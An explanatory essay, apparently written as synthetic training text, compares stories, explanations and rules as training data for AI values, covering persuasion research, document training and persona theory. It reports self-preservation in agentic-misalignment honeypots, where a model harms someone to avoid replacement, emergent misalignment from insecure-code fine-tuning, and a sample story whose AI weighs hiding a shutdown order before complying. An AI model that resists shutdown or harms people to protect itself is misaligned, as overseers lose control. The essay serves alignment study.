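# Stories versus explicit instruction as training data for AI values

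## Stories, explanations and rules as training data

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text. Their developers want them to learn values, such as honesty or a willingness to let people correct them, along with facts and skills. A developer can put a value into the training text as a rule, an explanation of why the rule makes sense, or a story in which a character acts on that value. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has trained models on both stories about AI and explanations of its principles.

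Two bodies of research bear on whether the form of the training text matters. Communication researchers and psychologists have long compared how well stories and arguments persuade people. In 2025 and 2026, AI researchers trained models on stories, explanations and rules and tested how the models behaved. The results depend heavily on the stage of training at which the text is used.

### How a language model is made

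Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the development of a family of open models as a sequence of training stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced.

Pretraining comes first and supplies most of the knowledge. The K2-Horizon models practised predicting the next token in web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, including about ten trillion tokens of synthetic (machine-written) text. At each step the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make that token a little more probable. In symbols, training lowers the loss

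L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, calls the product a base model. A base model has no fixed role. It continues a recipe as a recipe and a ghost story as a ghost story, and it can write the lines of any character in either.

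Document training applies the same procedure to a smaller body of text that researchers produce for a purpose, usually by having another model write it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines the kind that aims at values as training a base model, generally before any chat training, on documents that resemble pretraining text and contain facts, rules or motivations that should influence later behaviour. The documents may look like blog posts, papers or stories, and they have no user and assistant labels. For *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred types of document, split each type into subtypes and draft several documents for each subtype. A fresh copy of Claude then reviewed and rewrote the drafts. Document training is also called synthetic document fine-tuning, or midtraining when it falls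 between pretraining and chat training, though developers also use "midtraining" for other training at that stage.

Chat fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant by training it on conversations. Developers usually count the loss only on the assistant's replies, so the model learns to write replies rather than questions. The standard way to obtain replies that express a value is to put the relevant principle into a model's hidden instructions, collect its answers, and then train on the questions and answers with the instructions removed. This trains the model to behave that way unprompted. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, used this method with a whole constitution, a developer's written account of how its model should think and behave.

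In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of copying text, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For mathematics and code, a program can score an answer by checking the result. *It's Just a Small Weapon* used a second model to score each answer against the constitution. It trained with group relative policy optimization, which samples several answers to one question and credits each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average.

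The choice between story, explanation and rule therefore arises mainly in document training and chat fine-tuning. RL matters because it usually comes after those stages and may undo their effects.

### What counts as a value in a model

Here, a model has a value when its choices follow a pattern that holds in situations not covered in training. This definition leaves open whether the model feels or believes anything. A model that can quote a principle word for word but acts against it when it applies does not have the value.

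Economists similarly distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what they choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model states in response to general questions with its decisions in concrete scenarios. Early research on models' values relied heavily on survey-style questions. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), recent work has turned to scenarios because models' answers to such questions often differ from their behaviour. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) argues that this gap persists even when a model reasons explicitly before it acts.

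The distinction between stating a principle and acting on it matters especially in document training, because a model that has read thousands of pages about a principle will probably be able to repeat it. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* therefore tests recall and behaviour separately. The recall tests ask abstract questions, such as which three values are important, and score each point of the answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matches the traits in the training documents. The behaviour tests put the model into situations where the traits should show.

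Good behaviour during training also does not show which values a model has learned, since several values may fit the same choices. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training conversations in which the assistant always prefers cheeses like cream cheese to cheeses like Brie. A model trained on them may come to favour whatever is affordable, whatever is American, or just those cheeses. All of these fit the data, and only questions about something else, such as art or transport, can distinguish them.

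A value should also hold when acting on it means giving something up. Baines and colleagues invented a shipping office in which the model chooses a crew for each trading run, and a charter of rules sometimes requires a crew that is not the cheapest. They set the price of the required crew at a series of multiples of the cheapest crew's price and recorded how often the model still chose the required crew.

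### Narrative, exposition, directive and demonstration

*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020), a meta-analysis of experiments on people, takes its definitions of narrative and non-narrative communication from earlier research in the field. A narrative is a story with "an identifiable beginning, middle, and end" that gives information about scene, characters and conflict, raises a question or a conflict, and resolves it. Non-narrative communication presents "propositions in the form of reasons and evidence supporting a claim", as a brochure in a doctor's office does.

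The definitions need little change for training data. A narrative, or story, is a text in which particular characters experience events over time and something is resolved. Exposition states or explains claims, reasons or principles without telling a story. A directive is exposition that contains only instructions, such as a rule without its reason. A demonstration is a training example in which a person or an AI carries out the behaviour being taught, and it can be a story or a chat transcript.

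Whether a text is a narrative doesn't depend on whether it is true. Oschatz and Marker allowed for both fictional and non-fictional narratives, and a faithful account of how an engineer once switched off a real system would be a narrative too. An invented encyclopedia article about an invented AI is fiction, but it is still exposition. Much of the text in document training is fictional exposition of this kind.

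Constitutions are also exposition, with a varying share of directives. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) weigh clear rules against judgment. Rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but situations often arise that they don't cover. Judgment can adapt to new cases but is less predictable. Askell and colleagues generally favour judgment and try to explain the rules they do set.

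### One value in four forms

Under the constitution, Claude should accept a legitimate shutdown and should not undermine the ability of the people properly in charge to correct, retrain or stop an AI. A thief who has stolen the model's weights, or an employee who bypasses Anthropic's official processes, has no legitimate authority over the model. Claude may object openly to an order, but it may not lie, commit sabotage or copy itself elsewhere to keep running.

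As a bare rule, the value could read:

> If someone with the authority to do so tells you to shut down, shut down, and do nothing to prevent or delay it.

The same rule with its reason, condensed from the constitution's argument:

> If someone with the authority tells you to shut down, comply, and do nothing to prevent or delay the shutdown. Training is imperfect and may have left you with a mistaken aim that you cannot detect. The people who can stop you are also the ones who can find the mistake. Shutting down will do little harm if your aims are sound, and it could prevent a great deal of harm if they are not.

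For a chat demonstration, suppose that a warehouse manager tells the assistant in charge of the stock count that she will switch it off at six and give the work to another system. The training example contains her message and this reply:

> Understood. Aisles one to nine are finished, and I have marked where in aisle ten the next system should start. I would have waited until Friday, because a change in the middle of a count tends to cause errors, but that is your decision. I'll be ready at six.

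And as a passage of a story, with inner monologue:

> Rain had been filling the lower basin since noon, and Marrow, the program that ran the pumps, had kept the water off the road. At ten the duty engineer, Ilse Brandvold, came in with a signed order to take Marrow offline. The forecast showed four more hours of rain. Marrow could leave the order in the queue until morning, and nobody would notice. *I am sure about the water*, it thought. *But I would feel just as sure if something in me had gone wrong, and she could tell when I couldn't.* It put the forecast on her screen and wrote underneath that it would rather keep running until the rain stopped. Ilse read this twice and shook her head. So Marrow handed over the pumps one at a time, warned her about the valve that stuck, and shut down when she turned the key. She watched the gauges until the rain stopped at two.

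### Five differences between a rule and a story

Suppose a developer trains one model on texts like the bare rule and another on texts like the story, and the second model behaves better. The narrative may not be the reason, because the texts differ in several ways at once.

| Form | Genre | Shows the behaviour | Gives a reason | Format | Words that state the value or a reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
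| Bare rule | Directive | No | No | Document | 23 of 23 |
| Rule with reason | Exposition | No | Yes | Document | 75 of 75 |
| Chat demonstration | Conversation | Yes | Hardly | Chat | 11 of 52 |
| Story | Narrative | Yes | Yes | Document | 31 of 161 |

The figures in the last column depend on which sentences count as bearing on the value. The story's share rises well above a fifth if we include those in which Marrow hands over the pumps, as we surely should. Even so, a million tokens of stories would contain much less direct statement of the principle than a million tokens of explanation. The story also leaves out the argument that compares the harm of stopping with the harm of carrying on, though Marrow does consider that it might be wrong without knowing it.

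Most of the five differences can be varied separately. To isolate the effect of reasons, Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a model spec, another name for a constitution, around the same five rules. The first has only the rules, the second adds the values and motivations behind each rule, and the third instead adds subrules until it is as long as the second. The third version controls for length, because explanations make rules longer and length alone might help. A document can also give reasons in more than one way. The Google DeepMind team planned each text by deciding what trait it should embody, how the trait would show in action, and why the action displays it. The "why" might come from the model's own explanation, an observer, or the consequences.

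Baines and colleagues isolated the effect of showing behaviour. For two of the seven clauses in their charter, they removed every training document in which a model follows the clause and added an equal number of tokens of general description.

The effect of format is hard to isolate. Kutasov and colleagues turned documents into chats by having Claude invent a user question that each document, lightly rephrased, would answer. This keeps the content nearly constant, but the amount of training may still change because chat fine-tuning trains the model only on the replies. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compared documents about compassion for animals with question-and-answer pairs of similar content. The replies averaged 74 tokens, so the chat version gave the model about 0.19 million tokens to learn from, against 5.12 million in the documents. This comparison can't separate the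 effect of format from the effect of a 27-fold difference in quantity.

An experimenter can also remove the values from a text while keeping its form. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) uses a model-written handbook on careful work that mirrors the structure and tone of Claude's constitution but contains no ethics and no mention of AI. The researchers made training texts from the handbook and from the constitution with nearly the same pipeline. If both sets of texts changed a model in the same way, the values in the constitution could not be the cause.

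Genre is hard to separate from demonstration. A story about accepting shutdown needs a character who faces shutdown, and what that character does will be either a demonstration of the behaviour or a counterexample. An essay can describe what a well-behaved AI does in general, but if it follows one AI through a particular series of events, it becomes a story. A fair test of narrative would therefore compare stories with other texts that also show the behaviour, such as articles that reprint chat transcripts, and both would give the same reasons for the behaviour and contain the same number of relevant tokens.

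### A testable question and two measures

An experiment could use two bodies of text that convey the same value and differ in only one of these five respects. Two copies of one model would each be trained on one of the texts, and then both would get the same later training. The experiment would test whether the copies choose differently in situations that neither text described, and whether any difference lasts.

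A third copy, trained on an equal amount of unrelated text, is the control. Let p be the share of test situations in which a trained copy acts on the value, and p₀ the control's share. The uplift u = p − p₀ is the effect of the training text, and the text with the larger uplift in unfamiliar situations generalises further. Many tests measure misconduct instead, so a lower rate is better and a negative u is an improvement.

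How much a test differs from the training data matters as much as the model's score. A mild test keeps the task but involves a rule that the fine-tuning examples never covered. Baines and colleagues ran this kind of test with two clauses of their charter. A harder test changes the subject, such as from cheese to art. In a still harder test, researchers train a model on short conversations and then use it as an agent, a program that takes actions with tools such as email. In the best-known test of agentic misalignment, meaning harmful action by an agent to protect itself or its goal, the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by harming someone. Researchers call such staged temptations honeypots. A high score on a honeypot means less if the training data contained near copies of it, so Kutasov and colleagues prize out-of-distribution tests,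 which are unlike anything in the training examples.

The second measure is persistence, the share of the uplift that remains after further training:

r = u(after) / u(before)

If the trained copy acts on the value in 60% of cases and the control in 20% before RL, and in 50% and 30% after it, the uplift has fallen from 40 points to 20 and r is 0.5. An r above 1 means the effect has grown. The ratio means little when the uplift before RL is close to zero.

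Further training can favour the value taught by the documents, work against it, or do neither, and each is a different test. Kutasov and colleagues followed document training with RL that rewards harmless conduct. Baines and colleagues instead trained against the documents. They took 8,192 fine-tuning examples that fitted either of two motives and replaced 164 of them with examples that favoured the motive contrary to the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines whether the effects of document training survive later reasoning training and extend to realistic chat and agent tests.

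Persistence means something different in research on people. In the studies that Oschatz and Marker collected, researchers questioned readers or viewers right after a message and again days or months later, when they had had time to forget, think further and encounter other messages. A model's weights don't change between training runs, however long the interval, so only more training can weaken what the model has learned.

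## Absorption in a story and the weakening of objections

People often resist persuasion by arguing back, doubting the speaker, resenting the pressure or not reading on. According to an influential psychological account, stories persuade because absorbed readers resist less. A language model in training does not get bored, feel pressured or choose to resist, so the main reason for using stories with people may not apply to it.

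### From absorption to belief

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, called this absorption "transportation" and defined it as a state in which attention, imagery and feelings all centre on the story. They took the metaphor from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared the reader to a traveller who loses touch with home for a while and comes back a little different.

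Suppose a reader who thinks shopping malls are safe begins a story about a murder in one. The story takes up her attention, and she pictures the mall and worries about the people in it. Facts that count against the story, such as how rare mall murders are, come to mind less easily. Because she is reading for pleasure and nobody has told her what to conclude, she has little reason to watch for persuasion and forms few counterarguments. Green and Brock relied here on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read by default and that disbelief takes extra effort. By the end she thinks malls are somewhat more dangerous than before, although no sentence in the story states this.

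*Transportation and Need for Affect in Narrative Persuasion* (Appel and Richter, 2010) describes three ways a story can persuade. A story can weaken the reader's resistance, and it can lead her to imagine the events so vividly that she later remembers them as if they had happened to her. It also stirs feelings, including attachment to its characters, that can change attitudes without any argument.

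All three routes differ from weighing an argument, because an absorbed reader stays with the story instead of testing what it says against other things she knows. The contrast is less sharp than Green and Brock first described. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) reviews later research showing that attention rose and fell during a story, and that the more absorbed people also thought more about themselves and the real world.

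### Green and Brock's experiments

For three of their four experiments, Green and Brock used "Murder at the Mall", a true story adapted from a bestseller by Sherwin Nuland. A college student takes her little sister Katie to a mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. The events suggest that malls are unsafe, that psychiatric patients need supervision and that the world is unjust, but the text doesn't argue for these beliefs. After reading it, students rated their agreement with such beliefs and filled in a transportation scale of 15 statements rated from 1 to 7, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it." To check that the scale responded to the story, Green and Brock wrote a version in which a clown blowing bubbles gives Katie a fit of giggles. The average score was 73.9 for the original and 62.3 for this version.

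In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more transported half judged stabbings to be more common and thought better of Katie. They also leaned towards stricter rules for psychiatric patients, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Green and Brock only measured transportation here, so the influence could have run the other way, with already fearful readers finding the story more gripping. They checked this with another 50 students, whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks before the reading. Those earlier beliefs did not predict transportation.

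The second experiment, with 69 students, measured objections directly. Students reread the story and circled "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. Highly transported readers circled 4.13 on average and the others 10.52. This fits the idea that absorption weakens criticism, but it doesn't show that weaker criticism changed anyone's beliefs, because the students did the circling last and the sample was too small to test that link. In the third experiment, with 274 students, the more transported readers again held more story-consistent beliefs.

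Only the fourth experiment, with 258 students, changed how transported people were. It used "Two Were Left", in which a starving boy and his dog, stranded on an ice floe, each hold back from killing the other until a pilot rescues them. Some students read the story normally, and their transportation scores averaged 63.8. Others had to look for words too hard for a fourth-grade pupil, and they averaged 59.0. On a seven-point index of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, the normal readers averaged 4.86, those looking for hard words 4.65, and students who had read an unrelated story or none 4.50. The difference between the first two groups is about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34).

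This is the paper's best evidence that transportation causes belief change, but it is modest. The readers who hunted for words also remembered slightly less of the story. When Green and Brock adjusted for recall, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10), though it remained significant when they adjusted for the thoughts that readers had listed (p = 0.04). Raising transportation has proved harder than lowering it. Instructions to read like an actor preparing for a role made no reliable difference in the second and third experiments.

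The correlation itself has held up well. *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience* (Correa, Stone and colleagues, 2015) summarises a meta-analysis by van Laer and colleagues in which greater transportation, or absorption in a story, went with more story-consistent beliefs and fewer critical thoughts.

### Fact, fiction and fake

Green and Brock presented "Murder at the Mall" to some students as a newspaper report and to others as a short story from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told another group it was a physician's dream. The labels had no overall effect on the students' beliefs or on their transportation (absorption in the story). If readers guarded their beliefs carefully, a story should persuade them less when they know it is invented.

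Many students could not recall afterwards whether the story had been labelled fact or fiction, which might have explained why the label made no difference. In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock therefore had everyone mark the story as fact or fiction before reading it. Nearly all then remembered the label, but it still made no difference. In the earlier experiments, students who remembered the label correctly showed a few differences, but not in a consistent direction. Fiction readers gave higher estimates of violence in the first experiment, while non-fiction readers' beliefs matched the story more closely on two measures in the second.

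A stronger test is to tell readers that the story is a fake. Appel and Malečkar, in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, gave 186 British adults either a short version of the murder story or an unrelated story. They introduced the murder story as non-fiction, as fiction or as a fake, meaning an invented story that its author had passed off as true. The participants then rated how dangerous they thought psychiatric patients were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

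| Story and introduction | Average belief that patients are dangerous | Effect against the unrelated story (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated story | 3.90 | – |
| Murder story as non-fiction | 4.79 | 0.96 |
| Murder story as fiction | 4.94 | 1.12 |
| Murder story as fake | 4.46 | 0.59 |

Even the fake had more than half the effect of the fiction. Readers of the fake were less transported, which seems to explain why it had less effect than the fiction, although the statistical support is borderline. The fake had less effect than the non-fiction only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. So a warning about the source weakened the story's effect, but apparently more by reducing absorption than by prompting most readers to correct their beliefs.

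Transportation does not explain everything that people pick up from fiction. Green and Appel describe experiments in which readers repeated false claims from stories, such as that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia, despite a warning that the stories might contain errors. In related studies by Fazio and colleagues, readers who were more transported were no more likely to repeat such errors, and false claims in plain lists misled people more than similar claims in stories. Absorption may matter mainly for what a story's events imply, and less for incidental claims.

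### Two models of resistance

The extended elaboration likelihood model, which Michael Slater and Donna Rouner proposed in 2002, builds on an older theory about arguments. In that theory, people who are motivated and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely on shortcuts. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) explain in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* that, in the extended model, absorption in a story and identification with its characters together keep critical thoughts from forming. The model therefore predicts that a story can persuade people whose existing views would lead them to reject the same position in an argument.

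Slater and colleagues tested this with television drama. After an episode of *Law & Order* that favoured the death penalty, viewers supported it more, and their support no longer depended on whether they were liberal or conservative. A film sympathetic to gay marriage had no such effect. The researchers suggested that people were harder to persuade because the issue was so prominent in the United States at the time.

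In her entertainment overcoming resistance model (2008), Emily Moyer-Gusé distinguishes several kinds of resistance and proposes that a different feature of a story may reduce each one. One kind is counterarguing, which absorption should reduce. Another is reactance, the irritation people feel when a message seems to limit their freedom to decide. A drama that shows what happens to a driver without a seatbelt should provoke less reactance than an order to wear one.

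Green and Appel cite a meta-analysis by Ratcliff and Sun that supports both predictions. Stories provoked less counterarguing and anger than other messages did, and made people feel less that their freedom was threatened, even when the aim to persuade was obvious. So stories don't seem to work only by hiding that aim.

Lower resistance has a drawback. Krause and Rucker, whose work Green and Appel also review, found that stories make people process arguments less, including good ones. Their results suggest that a story helps when the arguments are weak, and that strong arguments may be more persuasive without one.

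### A story that did not persuade

Nera and colleagues expected conspiracist fiction to make people more inclined to believe in conspiracies. They showed participants a 44-minute episode of *The X-Files* in which elites plot world domination, the military hides alien technology and the government murders witnesses. One group answered questions about conspiracy beliefs before watching, and the other answered them afterwards. Neither the first study, with 78 people, nor the second, with 166, found that the episode increased belief in conspiracies. A Bayesian analysis of both studies together found strong evidence against any increase.

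Adornetti (2023) objects in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion* that Nera and colleagues never measured the same person's beliefs twice. The group that answered before watching may have been more conspiracist from the start, and in the first study it did agree slightly more with two of the beliefs. The objection has some merit for the first study, which had only a 60% chance of detecting even an effect of d = 0.5. But that study assigned people to groups by the last digit of their phone number, so any initial difference would have been due to chance. Chance is less likely to have hidden a real effect in both studies than in one.

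One possible reason for the failure is that the story appealed most to viewers who already half believed it and had little effect on the rest. In the two studies, people with a more conspiracist outlook enjoyed the episode more, and in the second this was because they found it more plausible and consistent. Green and Appel likewise treat plausibility as more important for transportation than whether a story is factual or typical, since people are readily absorbed by stories set on other planets.

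### What a model has in place of resistance

A model writes nothing during document training, so it can't argue with a document the way a finished chatbot can argue with a text that a user shows it. The table compares each part of the account of human readers with its closest counterpart in document training.

| In people | Nearest counterpart in document training | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
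| Attention to the story instead of the surroundings | None: every token in the text counts towards the loss | The training procedure |
| Imagery and feeling | Whatever the network computes about the scene and characters | Analogy |
| Willingness to go on reading | None: the developer chooses the texts | The training procedure |
| Counterarguments and reactance | None: the model produces no reply | The training procedure |
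| Sense that the events are plausible | The probability the model already gives to the text | Mathematics for the size of the weight change, analogy for its effect on values |
| Doubt about the source | Less use of text that carries signs of an unreliable source | Experiments with artificial facts |

The component of a language model called attention calculates how much each earlier token should contribute to the processing of the current one. It works the same way on a tax form as on a thriller, so it differs from the attention a reader gives to an absorbing story.

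If stories persuade people mainly by lowering their resistance, they should lose most of their advantage over explicit instruction when the learner doesn't resist. Krause and Rucker's results even suggest that a developer with good reasons for a value might do better to state them. These are inferences from people to models. Stories could still be better training data for other reasons, such as showing the behaviour being carried out.

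### Plausibility and the size of a weight change

The effect of plausibility on one training step follows from the loss. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score. If the token that really comes next has probability p, its contribution to the loss is −log p, and the slope of this loss with respect to the token's score is

∂(−log p)/∂(score) = −(1 − p)

Training therefore pushes a token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The push is 0.1 for a token given probability 0.9 and 0.99 for one given probability 0.01, so surprising text changes a model more, other things being equal.

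An implausible detail produces a larger correction in a model, but it can make a human reader less absorbed in the story. When Busselle and Vierrether put modern technology into stories set in the past, readers found the stories less realistic and became less engaged.

However, a large correction does not mean that the model has adopted the story's lesson. Marrow, the pump program, hands over its pumps and lets an engineer shut it down. If a model's pretraining text contained many machines that resist shutdown, it would initially assign Marrow's choice a low probability, and training would raise that probability. The model could lower its loss on the story by becoming more likely to accept shutdown in any role, or just by becoming better at predicting stories about pump programs.

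Genre also affects how surprising an event is to a model. A model assigns a higher probability to a ghost in a ghost story than in a police report, so the same sentence about a ghost would produce a smaller correction in the story. This resembles a reader's suspension of disbelief, but a reader who suspends disbelief is more open to the story's message, while a model may learn less from a fictional event it already predicts. The formula alone cannot show how far this affects values, so that has to be tested by experiment.

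### Signs of a reliable source

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence that a model can learn more from one source than from another. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two kinds of text: definitions, which linked an alias to a person, and questions with answers, such as that xyz was a queen. Each definition carried one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom.

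In a second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, which were all correct, whichever tag they carried. When the researchers asked about these aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference and the model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The effect was small, but it held across 20 runs with fresh aliases and tags.

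A tag made no difference when it was right only half the time. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag. The effect became noticeable in models of about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

This is the closest measured counterpart to a reader's doubt about a source, but it seems to work differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues examined the model's internal activity while it answered questions, and in their standard set-up they couldn't tell which tag a definition had carried. The model was therefore probably not recalling the source and then discounting it. The difference seems to arise earlier, when training changes the weights. When a definition was reliable, the weight change it produced was closer in direction to the change its questions would produce. The researchers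 think this is at most part of the explanation.

When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it unexpectedly did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, although the reliable tag did better when they merged the two stages into one.

A model might treat signs of fiction in a similar way. In pretraining data, statements in encyclopedias usually agree with other texts about the world, while statements in novels often do not. The model could therefore learn to generalize less from anything that reads like a novel. A fiction label, which hardly affected Green and Brock's readers, would then affect a model more, and writing training data as stories could make it less effective.

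The handicap might not be large, for two reasons. First, the tags marked statements that were true or false, and Marrow's decision to hand over the pumps is neither. Second, an ordinary label may work less well than a tag whose meaning the model has learned from thousands of examples. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and used the words "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model linked aliases to names more strongly after "is", but "is" gave no advantage over "is not" on questions about the person's life, such as which country they lived in.

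A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same stories about accepting shutdown, labeled as fiction for one copy and as real events for the other. If the second copy accepted shutdown more often in unfamiliar situations, the fiction label would be weakening the lesson. A developer who then removed the label would be presenting invented events to the model as real, which raises a separate problem of trust.

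## Identification with a character, and which character a model takes itself to be

A reader can be absorbed in a story without taking any character's side. Psychologists call taking a character's side "identification" and treat it as a separate way for stories to change beliefs. Language models may have a counterpart that requires neither attention nor feeling. A base model can write as many different characters, and training it on stories about one of them may change which character it writes as when a user asks for help.

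### Seeing events from one side

*Empowering Stories* (Isberner, Richter and colleagues, 2018) draws on two accounts of identification. According to the communication researcher Jonathan Cohen, a person identifies with a character by adopting the character's perspective and sharing their feelings. In the psychologist Keith Oatley's account, the reader takes on the character's goals and plans, then feels pleased or upset as events help or hinder them. A reader who identifies with Marrow, the pump program, hopes it can keep running until the rain stops, while a reader who is just as absorbed but identifies with Ilse, the engineer, hopes Marrow will obey her order.

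People may identify with characters they already agree with, so a correlation between identification and attitudes is weak evidence that identification changes attitudes. De Graaf, Hoeken and colleagues (2012), in *Identification as a mechanism of narrative persuasion*, therefore varied the perspective from which they told a story. In their first experiment, 120 people read about two characters with opposing goals, from the perspective of one or the other. The perspective affected identification and how closely readers' attitudes matched the story, and identification with one of the two characters statistically helped explain the effect on attitudes. In the second experiment, 200 people read a different story about two characters with opposing opinions, and identification with both characters helped explain the effect.

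This is good evidence that viewpoint changes attitudes, but weaker evidence that identification causes the change, because a story told from one character's viewpoint usually also includes more of that character's reasons.

Similarity to the character also affects identification. Hoeken and colleagues (2016), in *Story Perspective and Character Similarity as Drivers of Identification of Narrative Persuasion*, gave 120 people, half of them law students, a story about a lawyer in a conflict, told by either the lawyer or the opponent. A second study gave another 120 people, half of them medical students, a story about a general practitioner. Both the viewpoint and the reader's field of study influenced identification. An AI character in a training story can likewise be more or less like the assistant the developer wants to shape.

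### Borrowing a character's confidence

Identification might also change how readers see themselves. Isberner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who read about a stupid football hooligan did worse on a knowledge test than people who read a different story. In their own research, they asked whether strong protagonists make people feel more in control of their lives.

In their first experiment, 77 participants rated their ability to cope with difficult situations. At least a week later, they read excerpts from three Disney stories or watched the same scenes on film. One group's stories had heroines who stand up for themselves, such as Pocahontas, and the other's had passive heroines, such as Snow White. Among highly absorbed participants, ratings rose by 0.33 points on a seven-point scale after the strong heroines and fell by 0.05 after the passive ones. Less absorbed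 participants showed no reliable difference. The statistical test of whether absorption mattered narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068), and the same test for identification was further from it (p = 0.19).

The second experiment changed how strongly people identified with a character. Before watching the short film *The Butterfly Circus*, 28 people read a glowing review of it and 28 read a bad one. The film is about a man without arms or legs who becomes a circus star.

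| Average | After the good review | After the bad review |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 5.36 |
| Identification (1 to 7) | 5.54 | 4.61 |
| Rise in belief that one controls one's own life (scale 1 to 6) | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Rise in confidence in coping (scale 1 to 4) | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The review made a reliable difference to the belief in control but not to confidence, which had changed in the first experiment. Isberner and colleagues suspect that the four-point scale was too coarse. When they analysed absorption and identification separately, each helped to explain the rise in the belief in control. However, the two scores were strongly correlated (0.76 here and 0.88 in the first experiment), so the study can't show which of them accounts for the rise. The changes were also small, and the researchers measured them in the same session as the story.

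When a person takes on a heroine's confidence, half an hour of film has slightly shifted a character formed over many years, but a base model has no such settled character.

### Many characters and one assistant

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an account of how a model gets a character. They credit the idea to several earlier writers, name it, and review the evidence.

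Suppose a pretraining text says that Linda has asked her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, and that David secretly wants the job himself. To predict the next sentence well, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Through billions of such predictions, it learns to write as many characters, or personas, including people and AI systems, both real and fictional. Chat fine-tuning and RL then select and refine one of these personas, the assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with.

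Under this account, training the assistant on a message and a reply should make it more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that message.

The rule helps explain emergent misalignment, a surprising result. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to put security flaws into code without mentioning them, and the model then produced statements about wanting to harm people, even in conversations unrelated to code. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the examples are evidence that the assistant is malicious. When the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, supplying it is consistent with a helpful character, and the broad change does not appear even though the replies contain the same flaws.

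Statements about a character can also shape how a model plays it, at least when the behavior is a simple habit and the prompt names the character. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training data contained no German replies.

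Fiction about AI seems to supply some of the assistant's possible traits. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the first words of its hidden reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard example of a misguided AI goal. The researchers consider it very unlikely that Claude's training rewarded an interest in paperclips. The test shows where the model finds material for a bad AI character, but it is weak evidence of how often that character appears unprompted, because the opening remark already implied that the model had a secret goal.

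### Persona features inside the network

If the assistant is one persona among many, the parts of the network that represent villains in novels should also affect the assistant. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found such parts in OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned copies of the model, each on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. One copy trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

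To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into components called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often recognise what an active one represents. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after the fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then tested these features by steering, which means adding them to the model's activity or subtracting them while the model writes.

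Ten features had the strongest effect on misbehaviour. The most powerful, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned copies. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation would be. Four of the other nine features relate to fiction, including one for sarcasm by fictional characters, and a fifth relates to first-person narrative. So GPT-4o uses some of the same features for characters in stories and for its assistant.

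The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though the copies still scored zero on the misbehaviour test. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring a copy trained on insecure code back to almost no misbehaviour, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. If a good persona is as easy to displace as this bad one, a developer can't assume it will survive later training.

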